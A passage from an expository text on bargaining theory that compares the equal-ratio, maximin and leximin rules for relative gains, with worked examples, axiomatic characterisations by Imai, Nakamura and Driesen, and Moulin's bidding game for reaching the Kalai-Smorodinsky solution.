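The coefficients add up to 58, so a weighted average of the relative gains is always 1/2, and r* cannot exceed 1/2. All three weights are positive, so if nobody gets less than 1/2, everyone must get exactly 1/2, and the maximin rule has a single answer. If the repairer equalised the waits instead, each person would wait 7.1 hours, and Ann would get 32% of her greatest possible gain and Charles 58% of his.

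The maximin value also has the monotonicity property that Roth proved impossible for individual payoffs. If the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same, the smallest relative gain, r*, cannot fall, because the old agreements are still available. But a player with a larger relative gain can lose. When the third roof plan becomes possible, r* rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while the builder's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3.

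### At least two players get exactly r*

If r* is below 1, at least two players have a relative gain of exactly r* in every maximin agreement, which limits how many agreements the rule can select.

Suppose instead that only one player, i, were at r* and everyone else had more. The players could then choose i's favourite agreement with a small probability ε and keep the current agreement otherwise. Player i's relative gain would rise to (1 − ε)r* + ε, which is above r*. Every other player j would keep at least (1 − ε)ρ_j, which is also above r* if ε is small enough. Everyone would have more than r*, which is impossible because r* is the largest achievable minimum.

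For example, Nash's solution gives Alice a relative gain of 7/12 and George 1/2, so George has the lower relative gain. If they replace it with a lottery that follows George's favourite, plan R, with probability 1/13 and Nash's solution otherwise, Alice's relative gain falls to 7/13 and George's rises to 7/13. A higher probability of plan R would leave Alice with the lower relative gain.

It also follows that at least two players get exactly r* in every maximin agreement, so ties can concern at most n − 2 players. For each player who gets more than r* in some maximin agreement, we can choose one such agreement. The average of the chosen agreements is also a maximin agreement, and it gives all of these players more than r*. At least two players must still get r* in it, and they therefore get exactly r* in every maximin agreement.

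With two players, there is only one maximin agreement, and both relative gains in it equal r*. It is Pareto optimal, because any agreement that dominated it would also have a smallest relative gain of at least r* and so would be a second maximin agreement. This proof does not need free disposal. The maximin and equal-ratio rules are therefore the same for two players.

With three players, only one player's payoff can vary among the maximin agreements, so these agreements form either a single point or a line segment along which the other two players' payoffs stay at r*. The end of the segment where the varying payoff is highest dominates the rest, so there is always exactly one undominated agreement, though there can be infinitely many dominated ones.

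### Three players and a dominated answer

In Goel and Krishnaswamy's example, the feasible set has six corners. One is the disagreement point, at which everyone gets 0, three give a single player 1 and the others nothing, and the last two are (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The average of the first two players' gains is 0.6 at the last two corners, 0.5 at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and 0 at the other two. No lottery can raise this average above 0.6, so r* is 0.6, and only lotteries between the last two corners achieve it. These lotteries give player 3 anything from 0.6 to 0.7.

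All of these agreements solve the linear program, so a solver may correctly return (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Someone who runs the program only once may therefore recommend an agreement that deprives player 3 of a seventh of the available gain without helping anyone else.

The loss can be much larger. If ten neighbours compete for one roof repair and free disposal holds, their competition limits r* to 1/10, and the rule allows any payoff for the builder from 1/10 to 1.

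A second linear program avoids dominated agreements by maximising the sum of the relative gains while keeping each at r* or above. Any agreement that dominated the result would also satisfy the constraints and have a larger sum, so the result is always a Pareto optimal maximin agreement. The maximin rule has the property Nakamura calls intermediate Pareto, which the equal-ratio rule lacks. It requires every chosen agreement to be weakly Pareto optimal and at least one to be fully Pareto optimal.

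### Four players and no dominated answer to discard

Four players can tie in a way that Pareto optimality does not resolve. Suppose the grant now pays for three days of work by two builders, each of whom is free for two days, and the two neighbours still compete for one repair. If x_1 and x_2 are the neighbours' gains and x_3 and x_4 are the builders' gains, as fractions of two days' pay, then

x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 and x_3 + x_4 ≤ 1.5

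with every payoff between 0 and 1. The neighbours' conflict limits r* to 1/2, and both of them must get exactly that. Each builder must get at least 1/2, or one day's work.

| Agreement | Neighbours | Builders | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days for the first builder | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | No |
| Two days for the second builder | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 | No |
| A day and a half each | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4 | No |
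| One day each, the third day unused | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes |

The first three rows, and every division of the three days between them, tie under the maximin rule, and none dominates another. Maximising the sum of the relative gains does not break the tie, since the sum is 2.5 in all of them. The rule therefore does not settle the only matter the builders disagree on. Most people would split the work equally, but nothing in the rule favours this.

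Such problems can arise without any wasteful agreements. In another of Moulin's exercises, four people share time among three options. Ann likes only a, Bob likes a and b, Chris likes a and c, and Dave likes b and c. Ann and Dave never like the same option, so r* is 1/2 and a must get half the time. The other half can go to b and c in any proportion. More time for b helps Bob and hurts Chris by the same amount, so every division is Pareto optimal. Moulin notes in a hint that maximising the smallest utility "is not enough" here.

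When several outcomes tie under the maximin rule, someone using it to predict a negotiation can say only that the result will be one of them. An arbitrator has to announce one agreement, so the rule is incomplete advice, and whoever loses from the final choice will reasonably ask why it was made.

### When there is only one answer

With free disposal, the maximin agreements are the equal-ratio point K and every agreement that dominates it. The maximin agreement is therefore unique exactly when K is Pareto optimal.

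We can sometimes establish this without finding K. Suppose that disposal is free and that every weakly Pareto optimal agreement in S is Pareto optimal. K is weakly Pareto optimal, because an agreement that gave everyone more would have a smallest relative gain above r*. K is therefore Pareto optimal, so nothing dominates it and the maximin rule picks K alone. Kıbrıs calls such feasible sets strictly comprehensive, and notes that the egalitarian rule, which equalises absolute gains, is Pareto optimal only on them. The same reasoning applies to both rules, because the equal-ratio rule is the egalitarian rule after we rescale everyone's ideal gain to 1.

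In practice, the condition holds when any player who gains can pass some of the benefit to all the others, as when players divide money. It fails when one player's gain is of no use to anyone else, as with the builder's fee.

A second test does not need free disposal. If the weights that prove the bound on r* can all be positive, everyone must get exactly r* in every maximin agreement, so there is only one. It is Pareto optimal, because an agreement that dominated it would raise the weighted average above r*. The computer repairs and office music examples both pass this test. The weights for the office music are 3/8 for colleague 1, 1/8 each for colleagues 2, 3 and 4, and 1/4 for colleague 5. For every programme, the weights of the colleagues who like it add up to 1/2.

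A unique answer is not necessarily sensible. When the builder can pass on a hundredth of whatever part of the fee they give up, the maximin rule's only answer is the one described earlier, in which the builder loses almost half the fee and the neighbours gain almost nothing.

The maximin rule still satisfies the continuity axiom that Nakamura uses. Under this axiom, if a sequence of problems converges and the agreements chosen in them also converge, the limit agreement must be among those chosen in the limiting problem. The rule satisfies the axiom only because it still includes (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) among its choices when the builder can pass on nothing.

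### Giving every player some weight

Nakamura describes a family of rules that offers another way to avoid dominated agreements. A planner starts with a set of possible weightings of the players. Each agreement's score is the lowest weighted average of relative gains under any weighting in the set, and the planner picks the agreement with the highest score. If the set contains all possible weightings, including those that put all the weight on one player, the score is the smallest relative gain and the result is the maximin rule. If it contains only equal weights, the result is relative utilitarianism. Nakamura shows that the chosen agreements are always Pareto optimal if every weighting in the set gives every player a positive weight.

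One such rule adds 95% of the smallest relative gain to 5% of the average relative gain. In the roof problem with free disposal, it picks only (1/2, 1/2, 1). It picks the same outcome when the builder can pass on only a hundredth of the fee, because equal gains score 0.502 and (1/2, 1/2, 1) scores 0.508. The builder then keeps the fee, and each neighbour's relative gain is a quarter of a percentage point lower than under equal gains. A rule that always puts the smallest relative gain first, however much others lose, cannot pick this outcome.

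However, the planner must choose the 5%, and nothing in the bargaining problem determines it. With 1%, the rule would select equal gains again. It also does not break every tie, since all the efficient divisions of the builders' three days have the same smallest gain and the same average.

### When the players cannot use lotteries

The guarantee of 1/n and the fact about two players at r* both depend on the players being able to mix agreements by lottery. If the players cannot commit to a lottery, or do not judge it by its expected utility, both results can fail even when there are only two players.

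Suppose two players must choose between a plan worth (1, 1/2) and a plan worth (1/2, 1), with disagreement at (0, 0). With lotteries, the maximin rule picks an even chance of each, for expected gains of (3/4, 3/4). Without lotteries, r* is 1/2 and both plans achieve it. Neither plan dominates the other, so two players can have a kind of tie that requires four players when lotteries are available. At (1, 1/2), only player 2 is at the minimum, but the players can't raise player 2's gain by adding a small chance of the other plan.

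With free disposal, the equal-ratio rule picks (1/2, 1/2), which both plans dominate, so the rule is not Pareto optimal for two players either.

The guarantee also disappears. With plans worth (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), r* is 0.1, and replacing 0.1 with a smaller number lowers it further. If one player can gain only when the others gain nothing, r* is zero. The maximin rule then allows every outcome that leaves nobody below d, including disagreement, which is the only outcome the equal-ratio rule picks.

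When there are only a few possible agreements and no free disposal, the maximin rule can choose an outcome where the equal-ratio rule may not. If Alice and George cannot mix their plans, the smaller of their relative gains is 0 under P and R and 0.43 under Q, so the maximin rule picks Q. The equal-ratio rule selects nothing, because the only outcome with equal ratios is disagreement, and Q is better for both. Xu and Yoshihara note that the equal-ratio rule may be undefined on finite sets, and refer readers to a 2002 reformulation by Nagahisa and Tanaka.

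The equal-ratio rule picks exactly one point on any closed and bounded set with free disposal, even if the set is not convex. Xu and Yoshihara report that Conley and Wilkie characterised the rule in 1991 using weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance, restricted monotonicity and strong symmetry, which requires that everyone get the same payoff whenever the problem is symmetric.

The proof encloses the problem between two symmetric ones. The payoffs are rescaled so that d is the origin and every ideal payoff is 1, which puts the equal-ratio point at K = (t, t). The smaller set consists of (1, 0), (0, 1), K and everything below these points. The larger set consists of (1, t), (t, 1) and everything below them. The actual feasible set contains the smaller set by free disposal, and it lies inside the larger one because no feasible point gives both players more than t. Strong symmetry and weak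 Pareto optimality select K in both sets. By monotonicity, the players get at least K and at most K in the actual problem, so they get K. The same construction works for any number of players.

The proof doesn't require convexity, which would have made the smaller set larger. It also doesn't require full Pareto optimality, which the original two-player proof used in its last step. Anant, Mukherji and Basu kept full Pareto optimality in a 1990 two-player result, but only for a narrower class of problems, some of them non-convex.

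Nakamura characterises the maximin rule on the same broad class of sets. The characterisation keeps scale invariance but replaces weak Pareto optimality with intermediate Pareto and strong symmetry with anonymity. Under anonymity, a symmetric problem may have unequal answers as long as every rearrangement of a chosen agreement is also chosen. The other axioms are continuity, a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies only when all players have the same ideal payoff, and an equity condition due to Hammond.

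Hammond's condition, which also applies only when ideal payoffs are equal, concerns two agreements that differ for only two people. Suppose the second agreement gives the worse-off person more and the better-off person less, but still leaves the better-off person ahead. If the rule chooses the first agreement and the second is available, it must choose the second too, however small the gain and however large the loss. A rule that chooses (0.3, 0.9) must therefore also choose (0.31, 0.4) if it is available. Anyone who finds this too extreme has a reason to prefer a planner who gives some weight to everybody.

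When the two plans are worth (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), strong symmetry rules out both and leads to (1/2, 1/2), whereas anonymity allows either. Nakamura argues that it is hard to justify rejecting every Pareto optimal agreement in favour of one that is only weakly Pareto optimal. That seems right for an arbitrator, who could hardly tell two people to throw away half of what one of them could have had so that neither does better than the other. But the arbitrator still has to choose between the plans, and the obvious method is to toss a coin. If both players value the toss at its expected utility, it is worth 3/4 to each of them, so it should have been counted among the feasible agreements from the start, and the maximin rule would then have chosen it without a tie.

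## Breaking ties by leximin

The maximin rule ranks agreements only by the smallest relative gain, so it ranks an equal division of the builders' three days the same as a lopsided one. The leximin rule, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second smallest gain, then the third if needed, as a dictionary orders words that begin with the same letter.

To compare two agreements, we list the relative gains in each from smallest to largest and find the first place where the lists differ. The agreement with the larger number there ranks higher. This ranking is called the leximin order, and the leximin rule picks the highest-ranked agreement. In the builders' problem, if the first builder gets two days and the second gets one, the list is 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1. If each gets a day and a half, it is 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4. The lists first differ in third place, so the equal division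 ranks higher.

The lists do not record which player has which gain, so the order treats the players alike. It also ignores everything after the first difference, so gains of 0.3, 0.31 and 0.32 rank above gains of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.

### The procedure, round by round

Nobody has to compare every pair of agreements to find the best one. The following procedure reaches it directly:

1. Find the maximin value r*.
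2. For each player, check whether some agreement gives that player more than r* and everyone else at least r*. If none does, fix that player's relative gain at r*.
3. Keep the fixed gains as they are, and make the smallest gain among the remaining players as large as possible.
4. Repeat the check in step 2 at this new level, fix the players who cannot rise above it, and continue until no players remain.

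The procedure agrees with the leximin order because every maximin agreement gives the players fixed in the first round exactly r*. Maximin agreements can therefore differ only in what the other players get, and the next round compares those amounts.

| Problem | r* | Fixed in round 1 | What the others reach in round 2 | Leximin agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take everything, or all agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.6 | Players 1 and 2 | 0.7 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) |
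| Two neighbours and two builders | 1/2 | Both neighbours | 3/4 each | (1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4) |
| Moulin's time-sharing exercise with Ann, Bob, Chris and Dave | 1/2 | Ann and Dave | 3/4 each | (1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1/2) |

In the time-sharing exercise, leximin gives option a half the time and options b and c a quarter each. The maximin rule left the division between b and c open.

When the players can use lotteries, every step is a linear program. Step 2 should fix a player at r* only if no agreement that guarantees r* to everyone gives that player more. Looking at a single solution is not enough to check this. In the builders' problem, a solver looking for r* may return the agreement with two days for the first builder. The second builder then has exactly 1/2, the same as the neighbours, and fixing everyone who is at the minimum in that solution would wrongly hold the second builder there. The weights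 from the duality argument make some of these checks unnecessary, since a player with a positive weight can never rise above r*.

The first round fixes the payoffs of at least two players, and each later round fixes the payoff of at least one more. The procedure therefore takes at most n − 1 rounds. With two players, it stops after the first round, at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### Why there is one answer, and why it wastes nothing

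Leximin always selects a Pareto optimal agreement. If one agreement gives some player more than another does and no player less, its sorted list is at least as large in every place and larger in at least one, so it ranks higher and the other cannot be selected.

Uniqueness depends on convexity. Suppose two different agreements, x and y, tied for the top. They would have the same sorted list of gains but give some of those gains to different players. Let t be the smallest gain that x and y assign to different groups of players, so everyone with less than t gets the same in both. By convexity, the players can also agree to toss a coin between x and y. A player who gets t in both agreements still expects t, but a player who gets t in only one gets more in the other, and so expects more than t. The coin toss therefore leaves fewer players at t and doesn't change the gains below t. This ranks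 it above x and y, which contradicts the assumption that they were at the top.

Without lotteries, the argument fails. If two players must choose between plans worth (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), both plans give the list 1/2, 1 when payoffs are sorted from lowest to highest, so they tie under leximin as they did under maximin.

Free disposal does not change the leximin solution, because it adds only dominated agreements. In the roof problem, the solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1) with or without free disposal.

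### Imai's theorem

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved that the leximin rule for relative gains is the only rule with five properties:

- Pareto optimality.
- Scale invariance.
- Anonymity.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives other than the ideal point, which is Nash's independence axiom restricted to cuts that leave the ideal point unchanged.
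- Individual monotonicity on comparable domains, a weaker form of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom.

The independence condition avoids Luce and Raiffa's objection to Nash's axiom because it does not apply when removing possible agreements lowers a player's best possible payoff. The leximin rule satisfies the condition because relative gains do not change while the ideal point is fixed, so the agreement that ranked highest in the larger set still ranks highest in the smaller one if it is still available. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also satisfy the condition.

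Imai avoids Roth's impossibility theorem by weakening the monotonicity condition. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition, a player cannot lose when the feasible set grows and the other players' ideal payoffs stay the same. Imai's condition applies only when the combinations of payoffs available to the other players also stay the same. The two conditions are equivalent with two players, since there is only one other player, but they differ with three.

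The third roof plan, which gives the builder's fee to the neighbour whose roof still leaks, lets both neighbours have 1 at the same time. They could not do this before, so their joint possibilities have grown, and Imai's condition allows the builder's gain to fall. The condition still requires that neither neighbour lose. For example, neighbour 2 and the builder could already have 1 each, so nothing has changed for them as a pair, and neighbour 1 must not lose. Under the leximin rule, neighbour 1's gain rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

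Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, interprets the condition as guaranteeing that no bargainer can gain by destroying their own utility. This guarantee is much easier to accept than a promise that the builder will keep the whole fee whatever other outcomes become possible.

### How the axioms force the answer

The roof problem is small enough to show how the proof works. Every payoff is at most 1, and the neighbours' gains add up to at most 1. We want to show that the five axioms allow only (1/2, 1/2, 1).

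1. Start with a different problem, in which every payoff is at most 1 and the three payoffs add up to at most 1.5. It is symmetric, so anonymity and Pareto optimality require (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).
2. Remove every agreement in which the neighbours' gains add up to more than 1. The point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) survives, and each player can still reach 1, so by independence the choice stays there.
3. Drop the limit of 1.5 on the total. What remains is the roof problem. By monotonicity nobody may lose, so everyone gets at least 1/2. The neighbours can have no more than that, and Pareto optimality gives the builder 1.

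The general proof repeats these steps in each round of the procedure, using a problem that is symmetric among the players whose utilities can still increase.

Step 3 relies on an unstated assumption. Monotonicity protects neighbour 1 only if neighbour 2 and the builder could already get (1, 1) under the limit of 1.5, which would require neighbour 1 to take −1/2. Imai's framework allows this because players can throw away any amount of payoff, even below the disagreement point. The proof therefore needs the feasible set to include an agreement that neighbour 1 would veto.

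Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, notes that nobody knew in general whether Imai's axioms still single out the leximin rule when problems contain only agreements that leave everyone at or above d. The answer does not affect the rule itself, but it matters to anyone who thinks that agreements a player would refuse should have no influence.

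The independence axiom is also needed. Driesen constructs a rule that raises the players' relative gains together, as leximin does, except that it gives double weight to any player whose rivals, at their best, can gain only at each other's expense. In step 2 above, removing agreements puts the neighbours in this position, and the rule's choice moves from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (3/8, 3/8, 3/4). The rule is Pareto optimal, scale invariant and anonymous, and it satisfies a weaker form of Imai's monotonicity. But it violates independence, because the old agreement was still available after the removal.

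### Leximin on gains or on relative gains

Several theorems about "the leximin solution" concern a different rule, which applies the same order to the players' utilities without rescaling them. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, proved that this rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, individual monotonicity and independence of individually irrational points. The last condition means that the solution must not depend on outcomes that give any player less than the disagreement point does. The rule is not scale invariant. It gives Alice and George 22.5 each, which is the egalitarian solution, whereas leximin on relative gains gives Alice 16.15 and George 37.69.

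Chen also explains why monotonicity implies so much here without Imai's independence axiom. Monotonicity is much stronger when it takes account of every feasible point, including those that some player would refuse. Step 3 of Imai's argument depends on this feature.

The raw version is the one that fits John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit those who are worse off. Imai remarks that the 1983 theorem can yield a derivation of the Rawlsian rule with suitable changes. These changes are substantial, because Rawls's principle concerns who has least, and a player with little may have a high relative gain if little was possible. By relative gains, someone who gets 60 cents out of a possible dollar counts as better off than someone who gets half of a possible million dollars.

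Unlike leximin on relative gains, leximin on utilities is consistent. This means that if some players take their agreed payoffs and leave, and the others bargain again over what is left, the others reach the same payoffs as before. Thomson and Lensberg showed in 1989 that leximin on utilities is the only rule that combines consistency with Pareto optimality, anonymity and individual monotonicity. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, proves that if we replace Pareto optimality with scale invariance in that list, the only rule left is the one that always picks disagreement.

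Equalizing relative gains can produce a deal that one person wants to reopen after another leaves with their share. In the capped dollar example, three people share a dollar and the first can take at most 60 cents, so equal relative gains give them 23.1, 38.5 and 38.5 cents. If the third leaves with 38.5 cents, the other two have 61.5 cents to share, and the first could still take 60 of it. The cap now hardly matters, and equal relative gains would give the first person 30.4 cents instead of 23.1, and the second 31.2 instead of 38.5.

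### Unequal weights

Anonymity makes sense for an arbitrator who knows only S and d. It is less clearly appropriate in a real negotiation, where one side may make the first offer or have more skill. Driesen drops the axiom in two papers on weighted rules. Each player has a positive weight, and the procedure raises relative gains in proportion to these weights instead of equally. As before, it fixes the gains of players who can go no further and continues with the rest.

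Suppose that in the builders' problem the first builder has a weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of 1. The neighbours and the second builder reach 1/2 just as the first builder reaches 1, and then nobody can gain any more. The result is (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/2), one of the lopsided divisions ruled out under equal weights.

The 2016 characterisation replaces anonymity with a restricted form of consistency. When all but two players leave with their agreed payoffs, the remaining two must keep theirs, but only if their ideal payoffs in the leftover problem have the same ratio as before. This condition does not apply to the capped dollar, where the ratio changes from 3:5 to nearly 1:1. Driesen argues that the first person's better prospects after the third has left are little guide to what the second should have conceded while all three were bargaining.

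With that condition, and the requirement that everyone end up strictly above d, Imai's other four axioms single out the weighted leximin rules. These axioms do not determine the weights, so a theorem of this kind can describe how unequal bargainers behave, but an arbitrator cannot use it to decide how unequal to make them.

### What a player can lose

By Roth's theorem, a Pareto optimal rule for three players must break restricted monotonicity in some case. The leximin rule does so on Roth's pair of sets, where the third roof plan lowers the builder's payoff from 1 to 2/3.

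The builder loses much more in other sets. If the only new opportunity is a transfer that passes on a hundredth of what the builder gives up, the builder falls from 1 to 0.502. With ten neighbours competing for one repair, the builder falls to about 0.101, and each neighbour gains less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The builder would have a strong incentive to hide that the transfer was possible. Imai's axiom permits the loss because the neighbours' joint possibilities have grown from 1 to 1.01, and growth of any size is enough.

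The equal-ratio rule avoids these falls. Driesen shows that it also satisfies Imai's form of individual monotonicity, so Pareto optimality is the only one of the five axioms it fails.

The leximin rule also loses the solidarity with newcomers that supports the equal-ratio rule. Suppose two people share a workshop that only one can use at a time. The second person also needs a van, and each person's payoff is the fraction of the time they can work. Leximin gives each of them half the time. Then two newcomers arrive who need only the van. Leximin now gives the second person and each newcomer the van for a third of the time, which leaves the workshop to the first person for the other two thirds. The newcomers' arrival therefore raises the first person's payoff from 1/2 to 2/3.

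Under the equal-ratio rule, all four would get 1/3, and the workshop would be empty a third of the time. If the first person were limited to the old payoff of 1/2, it would still be empty a sixth of the time, and nobody else could use it without the van. As with the builder's fee, I find the leximin answer easier to defend.

### A jump at zero

Small changes in the problem can produce large changes in the leximin agreement. Let every payoff lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that

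x_1 + x_2 + εx_3 ≤ 1

where x_1 and x_2 are the neighbours' gains, x_3 is the builder's, and ε is a small number. We can think of the builder's fee as using up a little of the budget for repairs. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) for any ε from 0 to 1.

If ε is positive, all three gains rise together until they use up the budget, at 1/(2 + ε) each. No gain can then rise unless another falls, so the procedure stops. If ε is zero, the neighbours' gains stop at 1/2 and the builder's keeps rising to 1.

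| ε | Leximin rule | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.476, 0.476, 0.476) | (0.450, 0.450, 1) |
| 0.01 | (0.498, 0.498, 0.498) | (0.495, 0.495, 1) |
| 0.0001 | (0.500, 0.500, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.500, 1) |
| 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1) |

An arbitrator applying the rule to estimated payoffs would need to know whether ε was exactly zero or just too small to measure, because half the builder's fee would depend on it. The same problem arises in software, where a rounding error in one coefficient can determine whether the solver treats the builder as competing with the neighbours.

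The jump occurs because leximin gives absolute priority to the smallest gain. It lowers the builder's gain as long as doing so helps the neighbours at all, however little they gain relative to the builder's loss. When the rate of exchange reaches zero, the builder's loss no longer helps them, so leximin no longer imposes it. Pareto optimality alone does not cause the jump, since Nash's solution is also Pareto optimal and changes smoothly here.

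The choice of Nakamura's planner, who puts 5% of the weight on the average gain, also jumps, but at an ε of about 0.034. Below that value the builder keeps the full fee, and above it the builder gets the same as the neighbours. At this jump each neighbour gains a little under one percentage point, which is at least noticeable.

### The three rules compared

The table assumes at least three players, lotteries and free disposal.

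| Property | Equal-ratio rule | Maximin rule | Leximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks a single agreement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pareto optimal | Only weakly | At least one chosen agreement is | Yes |
| Scale invariant and anonymous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives everyone at least 1/n of their ideal gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent of cuts that leave the ideal point unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
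| Nobody loses when the set grows and the ideal point stays the same | Yes | Holds only for the smallest relative gain | Holds only for the smallest relative gain |
| No incumbent gains when newcomers arrive | Yes | Holds only for the smallest relative gain | Holds only for the smallest relative gain |
| Small changes in the problem change the agreement only slightly | Yes | No, though limits of chosen agreements remain among those chosen | No |

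For the maximin rule, independence means that if some feasible agreements are removed but at least one of the chosen agreements remains, the rule then chooses exactly the previously chosen agreements that remain.

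## Moulin's auction for reaching the maximin

Every calculation so far has started from the players' utilities, which an arbitrator usually does not know. Asking the players does not help much, because each side gains by hiding its fear of a breakdown. An arbitrator who did know the utilities could easily bring about the right agreement. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) explains that the arbitrator could announce the solution, carry it out if everyone agreed, and impose a bad outcome if anyone refused. Because this scheme works for any solution, we learn nothing from it about a particular one.

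Game theorists therefore set a harder task, called implementation. The referee writes the rules of a game in terms of bids, proposals and lotteries, without knowing anyone's utilities, though the players know each other's. The game implements a bargaining solution if, whatever the utilities are, it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium leads to the agreement that the solution picks for those utilities.

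### Threats that a player would carry out

This work usually uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. Suppose Alice can make George one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and George plans to refuse any gain below 60. Alice's best reply is to offer him 60 and keep 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing plans alone. But if Alice did offer George a gain of 10, he would be better off accepting it. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan must be a best reply from every point the game could reach, even if it never does. George then accepts any offer above his disagreement payoff, and Alice gets practically all of plan P. We can usually find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last move.

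Miyagawa (2002) shows in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* that Nash equilibrium is not enough to implement these solutions. Eric Maskin proved that a game can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule still picks the same agreement after a player's preferences change in a way that makes no alternative more attractive relative to it.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails this test even when two people divide a single good. Suppose player 1 comes to dislike shares smaller than the agreed one more than before, but feels the same about larger ones. No alternative has become more attractive to player 1 relative to the agreed share. But the agreed share now ranks higher on player 1's scale from 0 for breakdown to 1 for the whole good, so the solution moves some of the good to player 2.

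### How the auction works

Moulin's game, from *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, sells the right to make a proposal:

1. Each player bids a probability between 0 and 1, and all bid at once. The highest bidder wins, and a rule fixed in advance settles ties. Call the winning bid p.
2. The winner proposes an agreement, which may be a lottery.
3. The other players answer in turn. If they all accept, the agreement goes ahead.
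4. The first player to reject becomes a dictator with probability p. With probability 1 − p, everyone gets the disagreement payoff.

A dictator proposes any agreement, and the others must accept it or receive the disagreement outcome. Haake (2005), in *Two support results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in small object division markets*, describes the prizes as "fractions of dictatorship". A higher winning bid p weakens the winner's position because it gives the other players a stronger threat.

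A player's favourite agreement is worth a relative gain of 1 and disagreement is worth 0, so rejecting is worth p to any player, whatever their utility scale. The winner must therefore offer each of the others a relative gain of at least p, even though the rules don't refer to utility.

For instance, if Alice wins with a bid of 0.5, George can reject her offer and get a 50% chance of plan R, an expected gain of 35. She therefore has to offer him 35, and her best agreement that does so gives her 17.5, a relative gain of 0.58.

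| Winning bid | What the loser gets | What Alice keeps if she wins | What George keeps if he wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.538 (7/13) | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Winning is better than losing if the winning bid is below 7/13 and worse if it is above. If the winning bid is 0.4, the loser could do much better by bidding 0.41. If it is 0.7, the winner would gain by bidding less. When the rival's bid is lower, the winner could bid slightly less, still win and keep more. When the rival also bid 0.7, the winner could bid less, lose and collect 0.7. The only stable outcome is for both players to bid 7/13, which is r*. Neither can then gain, since a higher bid wins on worse terms and a lower bid lets the other player win and offer 7/13.

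### More than two bidders

Much the same reasoning applies to n players. Winning at a bid of r* or less is worth at least r*, because a maximin agreement gives everyone else enough to accept. A winner at a higher bid cannot keep more than r*, since everyone would then have more than r*, which no agreement allows. Such a winner may also be unable to satisfy the others. When three people divide a dollar, r* is 1/3. A winner at 0.3 keeps 40 cents, and a winner at 0.4 keeps 20. A winner above 0.5 cannot pay both of the others enough, so somebody rejects and the winner gets nothing.

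A winning bid p below r* cannot last, because some loser would want to outbid it. If none did, the proposal would already give each player the most that player could get while the others got at least p. Everyone would then have at least r*, which is more than p. But then adding a small chance of any player's favourite agreement would raise that player's gain and still leave the others above p, so the proposal could not have been the best for that player.

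Serrano reports the result for any number of players, but with three or more, simultaneous bidding can also have equilibria in which the bids are too high. Suppose three people divide a dollar, player 3 always answers first, and players 1 and 2 both bid 1. Whichever of them wins, player 3 rejects and takes the dollar. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can prevent this alone, because if one bids less, the other wins and player 3 still takes the dollar. These bids therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium, even though a bid of 1/3 would never do worse for either player and would sometimes do better. Goel and Krishnaswamy found a similar problem in their own game and made the players bid in turn.

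### The dictator assumption

The winner offers the others p because a rejection would leave the winner with nothing. A rejection has this effect because of a condition that Goel and Krishnaswamy point out in Moulin's model, that a player's favourite agreement gives the others no gain. We can call this the dictator assumption. It holds for Alice and George, for people who each want a whole cake, and for several senders who share the power of one wireless relay, if each sender's signal improves with every extra bit of power.

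Many other problems violate it. In Moulin's office music exercise, each of colleague 1's favourite programmes also pleases someone else. In the problem of dividing a dollar with one player capped at 60 cents, that player's best agreement can leave 40 cents for the other.

In the roof problem, the maximin agreement (1/2, 1/2, 1) is still an equilibrium outcome, but it is no longer the only one. The builder earns the same fee whichever roof is repaired, and so loses nothing if a neighbour becomes dictator. Suppose the builder bids 1, wins, and proposes a coin toss between the roofs. Neighbour 1 answers first, rejects the proposal and, as dictator, takes the repair for certain. The builder and neighbour 1 both get 1, neighbour 2 gets 0, and no one can do better by changing only their own plan.

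The assumption is therefore a serious limitation, and it excludes the example Roth used to show what goes wrong with three players. Goel and Krishnaswamy know of only one implementation that doesn't need it, Howard's 1992 game for Nash's solution. They leave open whether a game could reach the other solutions without the assumption, and suspect that none can.

### Does the auction break ties?

Goel and Krishnaswamy's example meets the dictator assumption. In it, any one player can take everything, or all three can agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). If everyone bids r*, which is 0.6 here, the result depends on who wins the tie.

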